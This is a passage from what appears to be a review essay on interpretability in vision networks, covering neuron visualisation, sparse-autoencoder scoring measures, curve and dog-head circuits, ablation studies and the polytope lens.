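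Asking people to predict what a neuron will do avoids the vocabulary. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least, then judged which of two new images would excite it more. When the examples were photographs, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

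None of the larger networks was clearly easier to interpret than InceptionV1, even though they have more neurons and so less need for superposition. The networks ranged from 6.8 million parameters, in InceptionV1, to 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The 80% is also a best case, because the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's range, and performance fell steeply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme ones. The experiment shows that people can learn something about single neurons from examples, but it cannot show that neurons are special because it included no random directions.

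Participants did worse when the examples were feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to excite a unit more. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined how far such images can mislead. They first added a small classifier to a network to tell photographs from synthetic images, and wired it so that a unit would respond to feathers in a photograph but to doughnuts in a synthetic image. The visualisation of this "feather" unit therefore shows a doughnut. Similar changes to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

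Their next test used an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated an image for each output class and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was near 0, meaning that a generated image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

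Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what visualisations can reveal. A visualisation finds the input that activates a unit most, or least, and these two extremes reveal very little about the unit's activation on other inputs. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting those activations from the extremes is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint.

They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. In the unmodified network, they tested only the output units, so their results leave open how well the method works for neurons in early layers. Some of their caution still applies to Olah and colleagues, who used synthetic images to rule out a subtle likeness between the cat faces and car fronts that excite one neuron. That conclusion is less secure than the evidence from photographs that the neuron responds to both. The rotation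 test is unaffected because it used only real images.

### Better directions than neurons

Neurons can be easier to interpret than random directions without being the most interpretable directions in a layer. If the layer stores features in superposition, those directions should lie between the neuron axes, and a method that examines only neurons will miss them.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for such directions in an early 256-neuron layer of a ResNet50. They grouped the layer's activations into clusters with K-means and took one direction from each cluster. They then scored every direction, including those of individual neurons, by the average similarity among the five images that activated it most. They measured similarity using the internal activations of another vision network.

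The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons and beat several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder. The advantage remained when Klindt and colleagues measured similarity by colour or by image label, though it was largest for colour and smallest for labels. They also tried adding two neurons together. Most pairs were less coherent than the better of their two members, but a good fraction were more coherent, and the neurons that made little sense alone gained the most. We would expect this if some features were spread over several neurons.

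There are two reasons for caution. First, when Klindt and colleagues checked their automatic judgements against the human responses collected by Zimmermann and colleagues, the agreement was moderate at best, reaching 0.71 only in early layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Second, K-means groups images with similar activations, so it has an advantage on any test that rewards similar images. Untrained networks also show a gap between clusters and neurons, so training cannot fully explain it.

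### Scoring the latents of a sparse autoencoder

Research since then has mostly compared neurons with the latents of sparse autoencoders. The most widely used measure is the Monosemanticity Score, which comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It asks whether the images that excite a unit are alike, and leaves the judgement of likeness to a second network. For a given unit, let aₙ be its activation for image n, rescaled so that its lowest value over all the images is 0 and its highest is 1. Let sₙₘ be the similarity of images n and m, which is the cosine of the angle between their activations in the second network. Then

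MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose two parrots excite a latent fully (a = 1) and a ruler excites it by half (a = 0.5). If the parrots have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler, the score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.45. Without the ruler it would be 0.8.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) gives this formula. Pach and colleagues print a version that divides by the number of pairs, which would give any latent that seldom fires a score close to zero. Their published scores of up to 1.00 make sense only as weighted averages.

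Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, with DINOv2 as the second network. In each of the five layers they tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. In an autoencoder with exactly as many latents as the layer had neurons, about 90% of the latents still scored higher than the neurons, so the advantage did not depend on having more units. The score also matches human judgment fairly well. In 1,000 comparisons between two sets of images, the set that people found more focused had the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were almost equal and 93.5% when they were furthest apart.

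The neurons' best score of 0.01 is suspiciously low, probably in part because of the rescaling. A latent is exactly zero for most images, so those images get no weight. An original neuron in CLIP, however, can be negative as well as positive. If it ranges from −4 to 4, an image to which it does not respond gets a weight of 0.5, and the score is then close to the average similarity of all the images. These neurons also come from a part of the transformer where no activation function acts on each value separately, so there was less reason to expect their axes to be special. The comparison supports the latents well but provides little evidence about neurons like those in AlexNet.

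### The second network's influence

The score also depends on which network measures similarity. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, calculated the average similarity between images in three networks. It was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another network for images and text) and 0.07 in DINOv3. CLIP's activations all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images look alike by its measure. When each of the three networks was used to measure similarity, CLIP consistently produced the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

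Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders on three networks and evaluated each autoencoder's latents using the network it was trained on. They also measured each latent's class purity, which is the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common ImageNet class among them. In the weighted version, images that activate the latent more strongly count for more.

| Network | Monosemanticity Score | Class purity | Weighted purity |
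|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.220 | 0.290 |
| SigLIP2 (also trained on images and text) | 0.586 | 0.285 | 0.358 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 0.346 | 0.244 | 0.417 |

The transformer trained on labels ranks last by the Monosemanticity Score but first by weighted purity. Its purity may be inflated because it learned from class labels. Still, comparing networks tells us little when each network is used to evaluate itself. Comparisons within one network are more reliable. When Jacquier and colleagues changed the autoencoders' training to make their latents more selective, both measures rose for all three networks.

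Filus and Pokuciński propose a measure that needs neither labels nor a second network. They treat each image as the set of its active latents, counting a latent as active when it is above its average in training. To score a latent, they take up to 1,000 pairs of the images that activate it. For each pair, they divide the number of latents active in both images by the number active in at least one. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates wings, beaks, feathers and branches, the result is 3/5. The latent's score is the average over the pairs.

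For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the new measure ranked latents much as the Monosemanticity Score did, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński then tested whether either measure predicts the effect of deleting latents. They trained a simple classifier on the latents, removed those it relied on most for a given class, and measured the loss of accuracy. On CLIP, with four latents removed, the correlation between an autoencoder's average score and the loss of accuracy was 0.86 for the new measure and 0.65 for the Monosemanticity Score. The two were nearly equal on DINOv3, and the Monosemanticity Score did better on BLIP2.

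These correlations may partly reflect how many latents each autoencoder could use at once. Autoencoders limited to ten active latents often had both higher scores and larger losses, and removing one latent out of ten is bound to matter more than removing one out of 64. The measure also gives higher scores to latents that fire in consistent contexts. A latent that fires for both beaks and branches could score well just because the two often appear in the same images.

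### Changing one thing in the picture

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) returned to human labels but added an experiment that Network Dissection lacked. It used photographs of birds, labelled with 312 attributes such as the pattern on the belly, and of everyday scenes, labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each label, a program chose up to three latents that together were active for the images with that label. Several latents may match a label that no single latent matches, such as "striped belly" if one responds to stripes and another to bellies.

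A latent can match a label by accident, for example by responding to the water behind a duck. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. A bird's attribute changes in 2,933 pairs, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and an object such as an umbrella disappears in 2,534 pairs. When a plain breast becomes spotted, the latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. If the "spotted" group switched on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" group switched off in 50%, with no changes the wrong way, the score would be 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

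Klotz and colleagues also ran every measure on an untrained autoencoder, whose latents are in effect random directions. This is close to the comparison that Szegedy and colleagues made by eye. The score for edited pictures fell almost to zero, and the match with the labels got clearly worse. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all latents, hardly changed. Its inventors meant it for single latents, not whole autoencoders, so averaging it is somewhat unfair. But a high average evidently doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found anything better than random directions.

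The edited pictures also showed a weakness of large dictionaries. In one common type of autoencoder trained on the birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked much earlier and then dropped sharply. With more latents, there are more chances for one to match a label by chance. Like Broden, the test can find only what people have labelled, and the edits are imperfect. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed, they rejected about one in ten.

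Klotz and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each attribute directly on the activations, and these classifiers matched the attributes much more closely than any autoencoder did. Each classifier uses a single direction, which it learns from the labels. CLIP's activations therefore contain directions that track attributes such as "striped belly" more closely than any small group of latents did, so at least part of the shortfall comes from the autoencoders and not from the network.

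## Whether a feature has a consistent job in the network

CLIP's activations contain a direction that tracks striped bellies, but that alone does not show that CLIP uses it to recognise them. Later layers might ignore the direction or use it as a sign of stripes in general. A feature's functional role has three parts: what in the image activates it, which earlier features and weights produce it, and what later layers do with it. Its job is consistent if the three fit together. For example, a neuron has a consistent job if it fires on dog heads, takes input from snout and ear detectors, and raises the score for "beagle". If it instead took input from a fur texture detector and raised the score for "rug" just as much, "dog head" would be the wrong name, even if all its top images showed dog heads.

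### From firing to function

Olah and colleagues think most features do have consistent jobs, and they summarise their view in three claims:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study these rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims about neural networks speculative and compares them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

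The claim about recurrence across networks is a separate matter. The argument for the other two starts from what a neuron fires on and ends with what it does. For a curve neuron, it can be set out like this:

| Step in the argument | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The neuron fires on curves and on little else | Many weaker responses to things that are not curves |
| The curves themselves make it fire | It responds to something that often comes with curves, such as clock faces |
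| Its incoming weights amount to a method of detecting curves | The weights that make sense are a small part of the total, or the rest detect something else |
| Later neurons use its output as evidence of a curve | Removing it disturbs things unrelated to curves, or disturbs nothing |
| So it is a real unit of the computation, and most of the network consists of such units | The neurons studied are untypical, or another way of dividing up the layer explains its effects better |

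### The curve neurons

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has ten curve neurons, each with its own preferred orientation. Cammarata and colleagues studied one of them, number 379, most closely. It seems to detect curves rather than clocks, although many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks. Its value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is possible to see exactly which inputs raised it, and these traced the curved lines in the pictures. Synthetic images made to excite the neuron also show curves, even when the procedure rewards variety.

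Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron. The groups were curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. Almost all the images that excited the neuron most strongly had a suitable curve. Strong activations are rare, though, and most of the images that excited the neuron weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. If each image counts in proportion to how strongly it excites the neuron, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

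The remaining 45% is the weakest point in the case. Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of it to labelling errors, because they found faint curves in many of the images when they traced the inputs. This is plausible, but they found the missed curves by looking at what had excited the neuron, so the check is not independent.

Drawings allow a cleaner test because the experimenter controls everything in them. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves at many orientations and radii. The most effective drawings drove the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference. The neurons also responded to a wide range of radii and somewhat to straight edges, so perhaps they would respond to any shape with the right orientation. To check, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when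 either line lay along its preferred curve, and responded most when both nearly did. As the researchers gradually rounded the angle into an arc, the strongest response rose at every step, so the neurons detect curvature as well as orientation. They are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

The incoming weights fit the same account. A curve neuron in layer 3b draws mainly on simpler curve and line neurons in the layer below, each connected to it by a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When the earlier neuron has the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, so the later neuron adds up evidence at each point for a short curve tangent to the arc. If the earlier neuron's orientation is slightly different, the weights are often larger at the end of the arc where that orientation fits better. Neurons that face the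 opposite way also inhibit the later neuron along the whole arc. The outgoing weights lead to detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, in the arrangement one would expect. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

If the account is right, someone should be able to write down a curve detector's weights without any training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reports that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The result has around 50,000 parameters but a short description, because the same rule applies at every orientation. Edges form lines, lines form early curves, and early curves and lines form full curves. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded much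 like the learned ones. They worked less well with colour and texture.

This is strong evidence that the method read from the weights is enough to detect curves. The learned neurons do at least something more, as their better handling of colour and texture shows. The family also extends beyond single neurons, because the ten neurons leave gaps at some orientations, and Gorton found additional curve detectors in those gaps among the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Even so, no other feature of a vision network has passed so many different tests, and it would be odd to call these neurons an arbitrary partition.

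### Dog heads facing left and right

Sceptics may accept that curve detectors are coherent units but doubt that dog-head detectors are. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways, which span three layers and inhibit each other. Later neurons receive positive input from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

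A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect of the inhibition. If l is the evidence for a left-facing head and r is the evidence for a right-facing one, the two pathways compute ReLU(l − r) and ReLU(r − l), and the final neuron adds the results. A clear left-facing head, with l = 3 and r = 1, gives 2 + 0 = 2. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that supports both directions equally, with l = r = 3, gives 0. Without inhibition, a neuron that added l and r would give 4 for the head and 6 for the jumble.

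A network could work with the cruder version, so Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the other one. The positions of the parts also make sense, since neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. The two pathways are not the whole mechanism, because some connections bypass them. But if they work as described, removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks should harm the recognition of animals that face right, and Olah reports that it does.

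The merged neuron responds to a dog's left or right profile, while another neuron responds to cat faces or car fronts. Whether each counts as coherent or as a mixture depends on how later layers use it. Visual similarity is not enough to decide, since even a dog's two profiles share few pixels. A later layer that identifies beagles can treat both profiles alike, but one that distinguishes cats from cars must separate what the second neuron has combined. A score based on the similarity of a neuron's top images can miss this distinction.

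### Where the car detector goes

The pure car neuron in layer 4c is also built in an understandable way, from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, so the argument made for curves applies up to this point. But the next layer spreads the car signal over its dog neurons, and after that no single neuron has the job of detecting cars.

Suppose four neurons in that layer all respond to dogs with strength 2, and the first two also respond to cars with strength 1. A dog produces the activations (2, 2, 2, 2) and a car produces (1, 1, 0, 0). A later neuron with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) gets 2 from the car and 0 from the dog, so it detects cars. Another with weights (0, 0, 1, 1) gets 0 from the car and 4 from the dog, so it detects dogs. The car and dog features therefore both have consistent jobs, but each feature is a direction in the layer's activation space rather than a single neuron.

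The first neuron responds twice as strongly to dogs as to cars, so its top images are all dogs. Removing it halves the car signal, from 2 to 1, but leaves the dog signal at 4. Anyone who had labelled it "dog" would have wrongly predicted a weaker dog signal.

Olah and colleagues can accommodate this case because their claim was always about directions. They see it as a sign that the mixing is in some sense deliberate, since the network had a pure car neuron and then did not keep it. But this makes their claim harder to refute. If a neuron with a clear job counts as evidence for features, and one without a clear job counts as superposition, examining neurons cannot settle the question. Somebody has to find the directions and show that later layers use them.

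### Removing one neuron at a time

The usual test of use is removal. An experimenter sets a neuron's output to zero for every image and checks what the network then gets wrong. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether neurons that favour one class matter more than others. They scored each neuron's class selectivity as

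(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ₂ its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that fires only on dogs scores 1.

A neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage its removal caused. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs of ten classes, it was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that research based on highly selective neurons may be misleading.

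However, their measure would miss a curve detector. Cups, wheels and snakes all have curves, so even a perfect curve neuron would have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. They also measured damage over all classes together, which hides damage to a single class.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy for each class separately. They removed a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. A 50-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points, so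 both teams' results can be right. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

With 365 classes to choose from, the worst-hit class will show a sizeable loss partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer at random, removing one rotated axis at a time and again recording the worst-hit class. The losses were smaller than those from removing real neurons, so the real neurons are more specialised than random directions in their effects as well as in the images that excite them.

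They also tested whether a neuron's apparent meaning predicts its effect. Using neurons from three copies of AlexNet, they trained a simple classifier to predict which class's accuracy would fall most if a neuron were removed, based on how well the neuron matched some 1,200 labelled concepts. The classifier's first guess was right for 39% of the neurons in two other copies, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes. The labels therefore carry information about what the neurons do, although the first guess was still wrong for most neurons.

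How much single neurons specialise depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained one network with dropout, switching off a random half of this layer's neurons at each training step. Accuracy was two percentage points lower, no single neuron mattered much to any class, and far fewer neurons matched a concept. The network still held the information, but it was spread across more neurons.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) moved from single neurons to small sets in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They tested how well the network could tell one class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. The four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

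| Neurons removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 neurons lowered accuracy over all classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The ski resort result is typical. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important neurons for each class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues chose the neurons using the training images and measured the damage on new ones, which guards against the damage being merely a product of selecting the most harmful neurons. The neurons chosen for ski resorts detect snow and mountains, which the selection method did not guarantee.

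Image generators show more directly what a neuron does, because its effect appears in the picture. Bau and colleagues removed 20 neurons associated with trees from a network that generates outdoor church scenes. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network drew the parts of buildings that the trees would have hidden. Switching on 20 door neurons added a door where a window had been, but not on a tree or in the sky. These neurons seem to represent a door that fits its surroundings more than a fixed pattern of pixels.

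*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), reviewing earlier experiments, points out that removal shows what a trained network depends on, not what a network needs to learn to work well. It also notes that removing a neuron does not always damage the class that neuron favours. The example of the dogs and cars would lead us to expect this, so a surprising result from removing one neuron is weak evidence against features.

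### Groups of neurons

If several neurons share a job, it may be better to test groups of neurons than single ones. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to choose the groups. It measures the strength of the link between two neurons by either the size of the weight between them or how closely their activations correlate, then divides the network where the links are weak. The researchers compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

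They called a group important if removing it lowers accuracy, and coherent if its neurons do the same job. They had two main measures of coherence. The first was the gap in lost accuracy between the most and least affected classes when the group is removed, which should be wide if the group serves one class. The second was how strongly a single synthetic image can activate the whole group. They compared each group with random groups using the score 2x / (x + μ), where x is the group's result and μ is the random groups' average. The score is 1 when the two are equal and 1.2 when x is one and a half times μ.

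Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, gives the full results. The ranges below cover four ways of forming the groups.

| Network | Importance | Gap between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 1.06–1.21 | 0.79–0.88 | 1.04–1.08 |
| Similar network, small photographs | 0.68–0.96 | 0.41–0.70 | 0.87–1.38 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.81–1.08 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.93–1.00 |

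The typical group was clearly more important than random neurons only in VGG-16. In the other networks, unusually many groups still ranked near the top when compared with random sets of neurons, so the algorithm found some important groups among many unimportant ones.

Groups formed from correlated activations have an unfair advantage on the last measure, because neurons that usually fire together are easy to excite together. This probably explains most of the high scores in the network for small photographs, where groups formed from weights alone scored only 0.87 and 1.01. In VGG-16, though, groups formed from weights did about as well as the others, so some neurons with strong connections to the same neighbours appear to respond to related things.

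The gap between classes was narrower than for random groups in every case in the table. Filan thinks this is a problem for the standard view, because some features should matter more to certain classes than to others, as they did when Zhou and colleagues removed single neurons. Perhaps the algorithm groups neurons that serve many classes. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, offers some support for this. It reports that circuits for different categories shared anywhere from under 1% to over 99% of their parts. If two categories share nearly all their parts, no group of neurons could belong to only one of them.

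### Chosen examples

A critic can fairly ask how many neurons the researchers passed over to find cases as attractive as curves, dog heads and cars. One reply is that some of the neurons they explained were unexpected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in layer 3a that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth texture on the other. These neurons seem to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

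A better reply to the charge of selection is to count how many neurons are understood. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the early neurons into families rather than choosing a few examples. According to Olah, by 2020 the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The proportion must then have been below 30% in the later layers, which contain the disputed object detectors. The removal experiments are less open to the charge because they cover every neuron in a layer or every class, but they show that a neuron has specific effects without explaining how it produces them.

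InceptionV1 may have more meaningful features than some other networks. Filan trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun, a game in which a character earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The networks had low error on test images, yet Filan could not find a direction that accurately tracked the distance between the character and the coin. Some edited images in which the character reached the coin got no predicted reward, while an image optimised to increase the predicted reward got 724. Olah also reports that some networks trained on Atari games seem to have few meaningful features. So good performance on a task does not guarantee that a network has the features we would expect.

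### Networks that change a representation gradually

Another objection is based on residual networks, a newer design in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input, so that x becomes x + f(x). With dozens of blocks, each may change the representation only slightly, in which case it is a mistake to look for a single layer where parts are combined into a car.

However, a network can still have features if its activations change gradually from block to block. If five blocks each add 0.2 to the activation along a "car" direction, together they build a car feature of strength 1. The objection does undermine the assumption that each layer performs one distinct step of a circuit.

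There is less evidence from residual networks, and it is more mixed. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their removal test on a late layer of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, removing single neurons again had more specialised effects than removing random directions. But in Filan's results, groups of neurons in a ResNet18 scored only between 0.93 and 0.98 for importance, so removing a typical group did no more harm than removing a random one. Transformers also add each layer's output to its input, so the same difficulty arises with them.

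### Circuits in vision transformers

Recent work on transformers mostly uses transcoders. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes every token separately. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active latents, like those of a sparse autoencoder. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) explains that transcoders suit the study of circuits because they stand in for the computation itself, so researchers can trace and alter the links between latents. With autoencoders, those links usually depend on the images used to measure them, which makes it hard to tell whether a pathway works the same way for all images.

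*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a transcoder for every MLP in a model that handles images and text, replaces the MLPs with the transcoders, and searches for the smallest set of latents responsible for a given ability. *Metonymic Circuits* looks for the concrete things in an image that lead a vision transformer to an abstract concept. Both explain selected abilities, which is much less than explaining a whole network. The explanations are also not always compact. The transcoders in *Metonymic Circuits* keep 1,024 latents active at a time, while the activations of many vision transformers have only 768 dimensions.

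A transcoder never reproduces its MLP exactly, so researchers often add an error term that contains whatever it missed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that with these terms the substitute model matches the original perfectly on any given input. The match is therefore no evidence that the latents explain anything, and the useful test of such a circuit is to remove the error terms.

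The clearest figures in the review come from a small language model, so they are only a rough guide to vision. On a test of grammar, about 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the circuits that the researchers interpreted were smaller and scored 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model, so even the part with a clear job depended on an unexplained remainder.

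## The shape of the regions that a network assigns to a category

Researchers usually trace circuits one feature at a time, but they can also take all the images that a network calls "dog" and look at where those images lie in activation space. If the images fill one simple region, the category is more coherent than if they are scattered in fragments, and this can be true even if no single neuron detects dogs. The test needs care because every ReLU network, even an untrained one, divides its space into simple regions.

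### Seven regions from three lines

Suppose a layer has two inputs, x and y, and three neurons. One fires when x > 0, another when y > 0, and the last when x + y > 1. Each neuron's boundary is a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. The first line divides the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first and splits both regions, making four. The third crosses both of the others, so it passes through three of the four regions and splits each of them, making seven. Three neurons have eight possible patterns of on and off, but the last neuron cannot fire alone here, because x + y cannot exceed 1 when neither x nor y is positive.

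The same argument works in any number of dimensions. With d inputs, each new boundary is a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions. The earlier boundaries cut this surface into pieces, and each piece splits one region. Adding up the pieces gives the largest number of regions that n neurons can make:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For three neurons and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Ten neurons with two inputs can make at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, but with ten or more inputs they can make all 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For 256 neurons with at least 256 inputs, the limit is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

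A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes, flat-sided regions within which the network acts as a single linear function. For example, suppose a network with inputs x and y has the output 2 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 3 × ReLU(x + y − 1). Where x and y are positive and add up to less than 1, the last term is zero and the output is 2x + y. Where they are positive and add up to more than 1, the output is 3 − x − 2y. The two formulas agree on the line x + y = 1, so the output changes slope there but does not jump. Deeper layers add boundaries that bend where they cross earlier ones.

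Every polytope is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region that a network assigns to "dog" need not be convex, because it consists of parts of many polytopes. Together, polytopes can form a category region of any shape, including one in separate fragments, just as square tiles can form a picture of any shape.

### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) proposed that a network's features are groups of neighbouring polytopes. The paper gives each polytope a code, with a 1 for every neuron that fires and a 0 for every one that does not. In the example above, the polytopes on either side of the last line have the codes 110 and 111. Neighbours differ in only one neuron, so unless that neuron has unusually large weights, the network treats activations in the two polytopes almost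 alike. Activations with similar codes should therefore tend to have similar meanings.

This modifies the idea that features are directions but does not replace it. Within one polytope, a direction has a fixed effect. But multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number can move them into another polytope without changing their direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

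To see whether nearby activations share a meaning, researchers applied an algorithm that finds dense clumps of points to activations from layer 4c of InceptionV1. Most clumps had one recognisable subject, such as a particular kind of animal. Clustering the codes, which record whether each neuron fires but not how strongly, also produced groups with a shared meaning. The published examples of these groups come from a small version of GPT-2, a language model.

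This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular. Black and colleagues judged the clusters by eye, and they remark that any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations should also work. If so, the closeness of the activations alone may explain the result. They also found directions in both GPT-2 and InceptionV1 that kept largely the same meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, which would be surprising if meaning generally changed from one group of polytopes to the next.

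The density of boundaries is a better test. If polytopes follow meaning, a network should place boundaries more densely between a dog and a banana than between two dogs. Black and colleagues counted the places where two codes differ and divided by the distance between the activations, because the dog and the banana are also further apart. For example, two dogs at a distance of 10 whose codes differ in 300 places have a density of 30, while a dog and a banana at a distance of 20 whose codes differ in 660 places have a density of 33.

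In the trained network, the density was lower between photographs of the same class than between photographs of different classes. The difference was small but much too consistent to be chance, and it grew towards the output. This makes sense, because two photographs of dogs may share few lines and curves but will share fur and faces. In an untrained copy of the network, the density was no lower within classes than between them, so the pattern comes from training.

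Another prediction partly failed. If boundaries mark where meaning changes, scaling an activation up or down should change the predicted class mainly where boundaries are dense. When Black and colleagues scaled activations down, they found a dense shell of boundaries, roughly halfway to zero in one layer, but they also found the shell for activations made of random noise. When they scaled activations up, the boundaries thinned out, but the predicted class still changed often.

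One objection is that every ReLU network has polytopes, so their existence is no evidence of what a particular network has learned. The comparison with the untrained copy partly answers this. Defenders of the polytope lens add that it is meant to explain what a purely linear description cannot. But those who treat features as directions never claimed that networks are linear. They think the ReLUs turn one layer's meaningful directions into the next layer's, and that nobody needs to track the polytopes in between.

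A more specific objection is that a feature that depended on a particular polytope would be very fragile in transformers, which rescale a token's activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. Suppose that one axis represents cats and another represents grass. A cat alone, at (3, 0), becomes (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1, but a cat on grass, at (3, 4), becomes (0.6, 0.8). A neuron that fires only when the cat value exceeds 0.8 would fire for the cat alone but not for the cat on grass, although the evidence for a cat is the same. If the feature were a direction instead, rescaling would only weaken it without changing its meaning.

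Defenders of the polytope lens accept that rescaling may favour directions, but reply that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful. For instance, if every boundary passed through the origin, rescaling an activation would never move it across one, and each polytope would be a set of directions. This reply is fair, but it leaves less for the lens to explain in transformers. A single polytope is also far too small to be a category, so the shape of the larger region has to be tested separately.

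### Why a natural category might be convex

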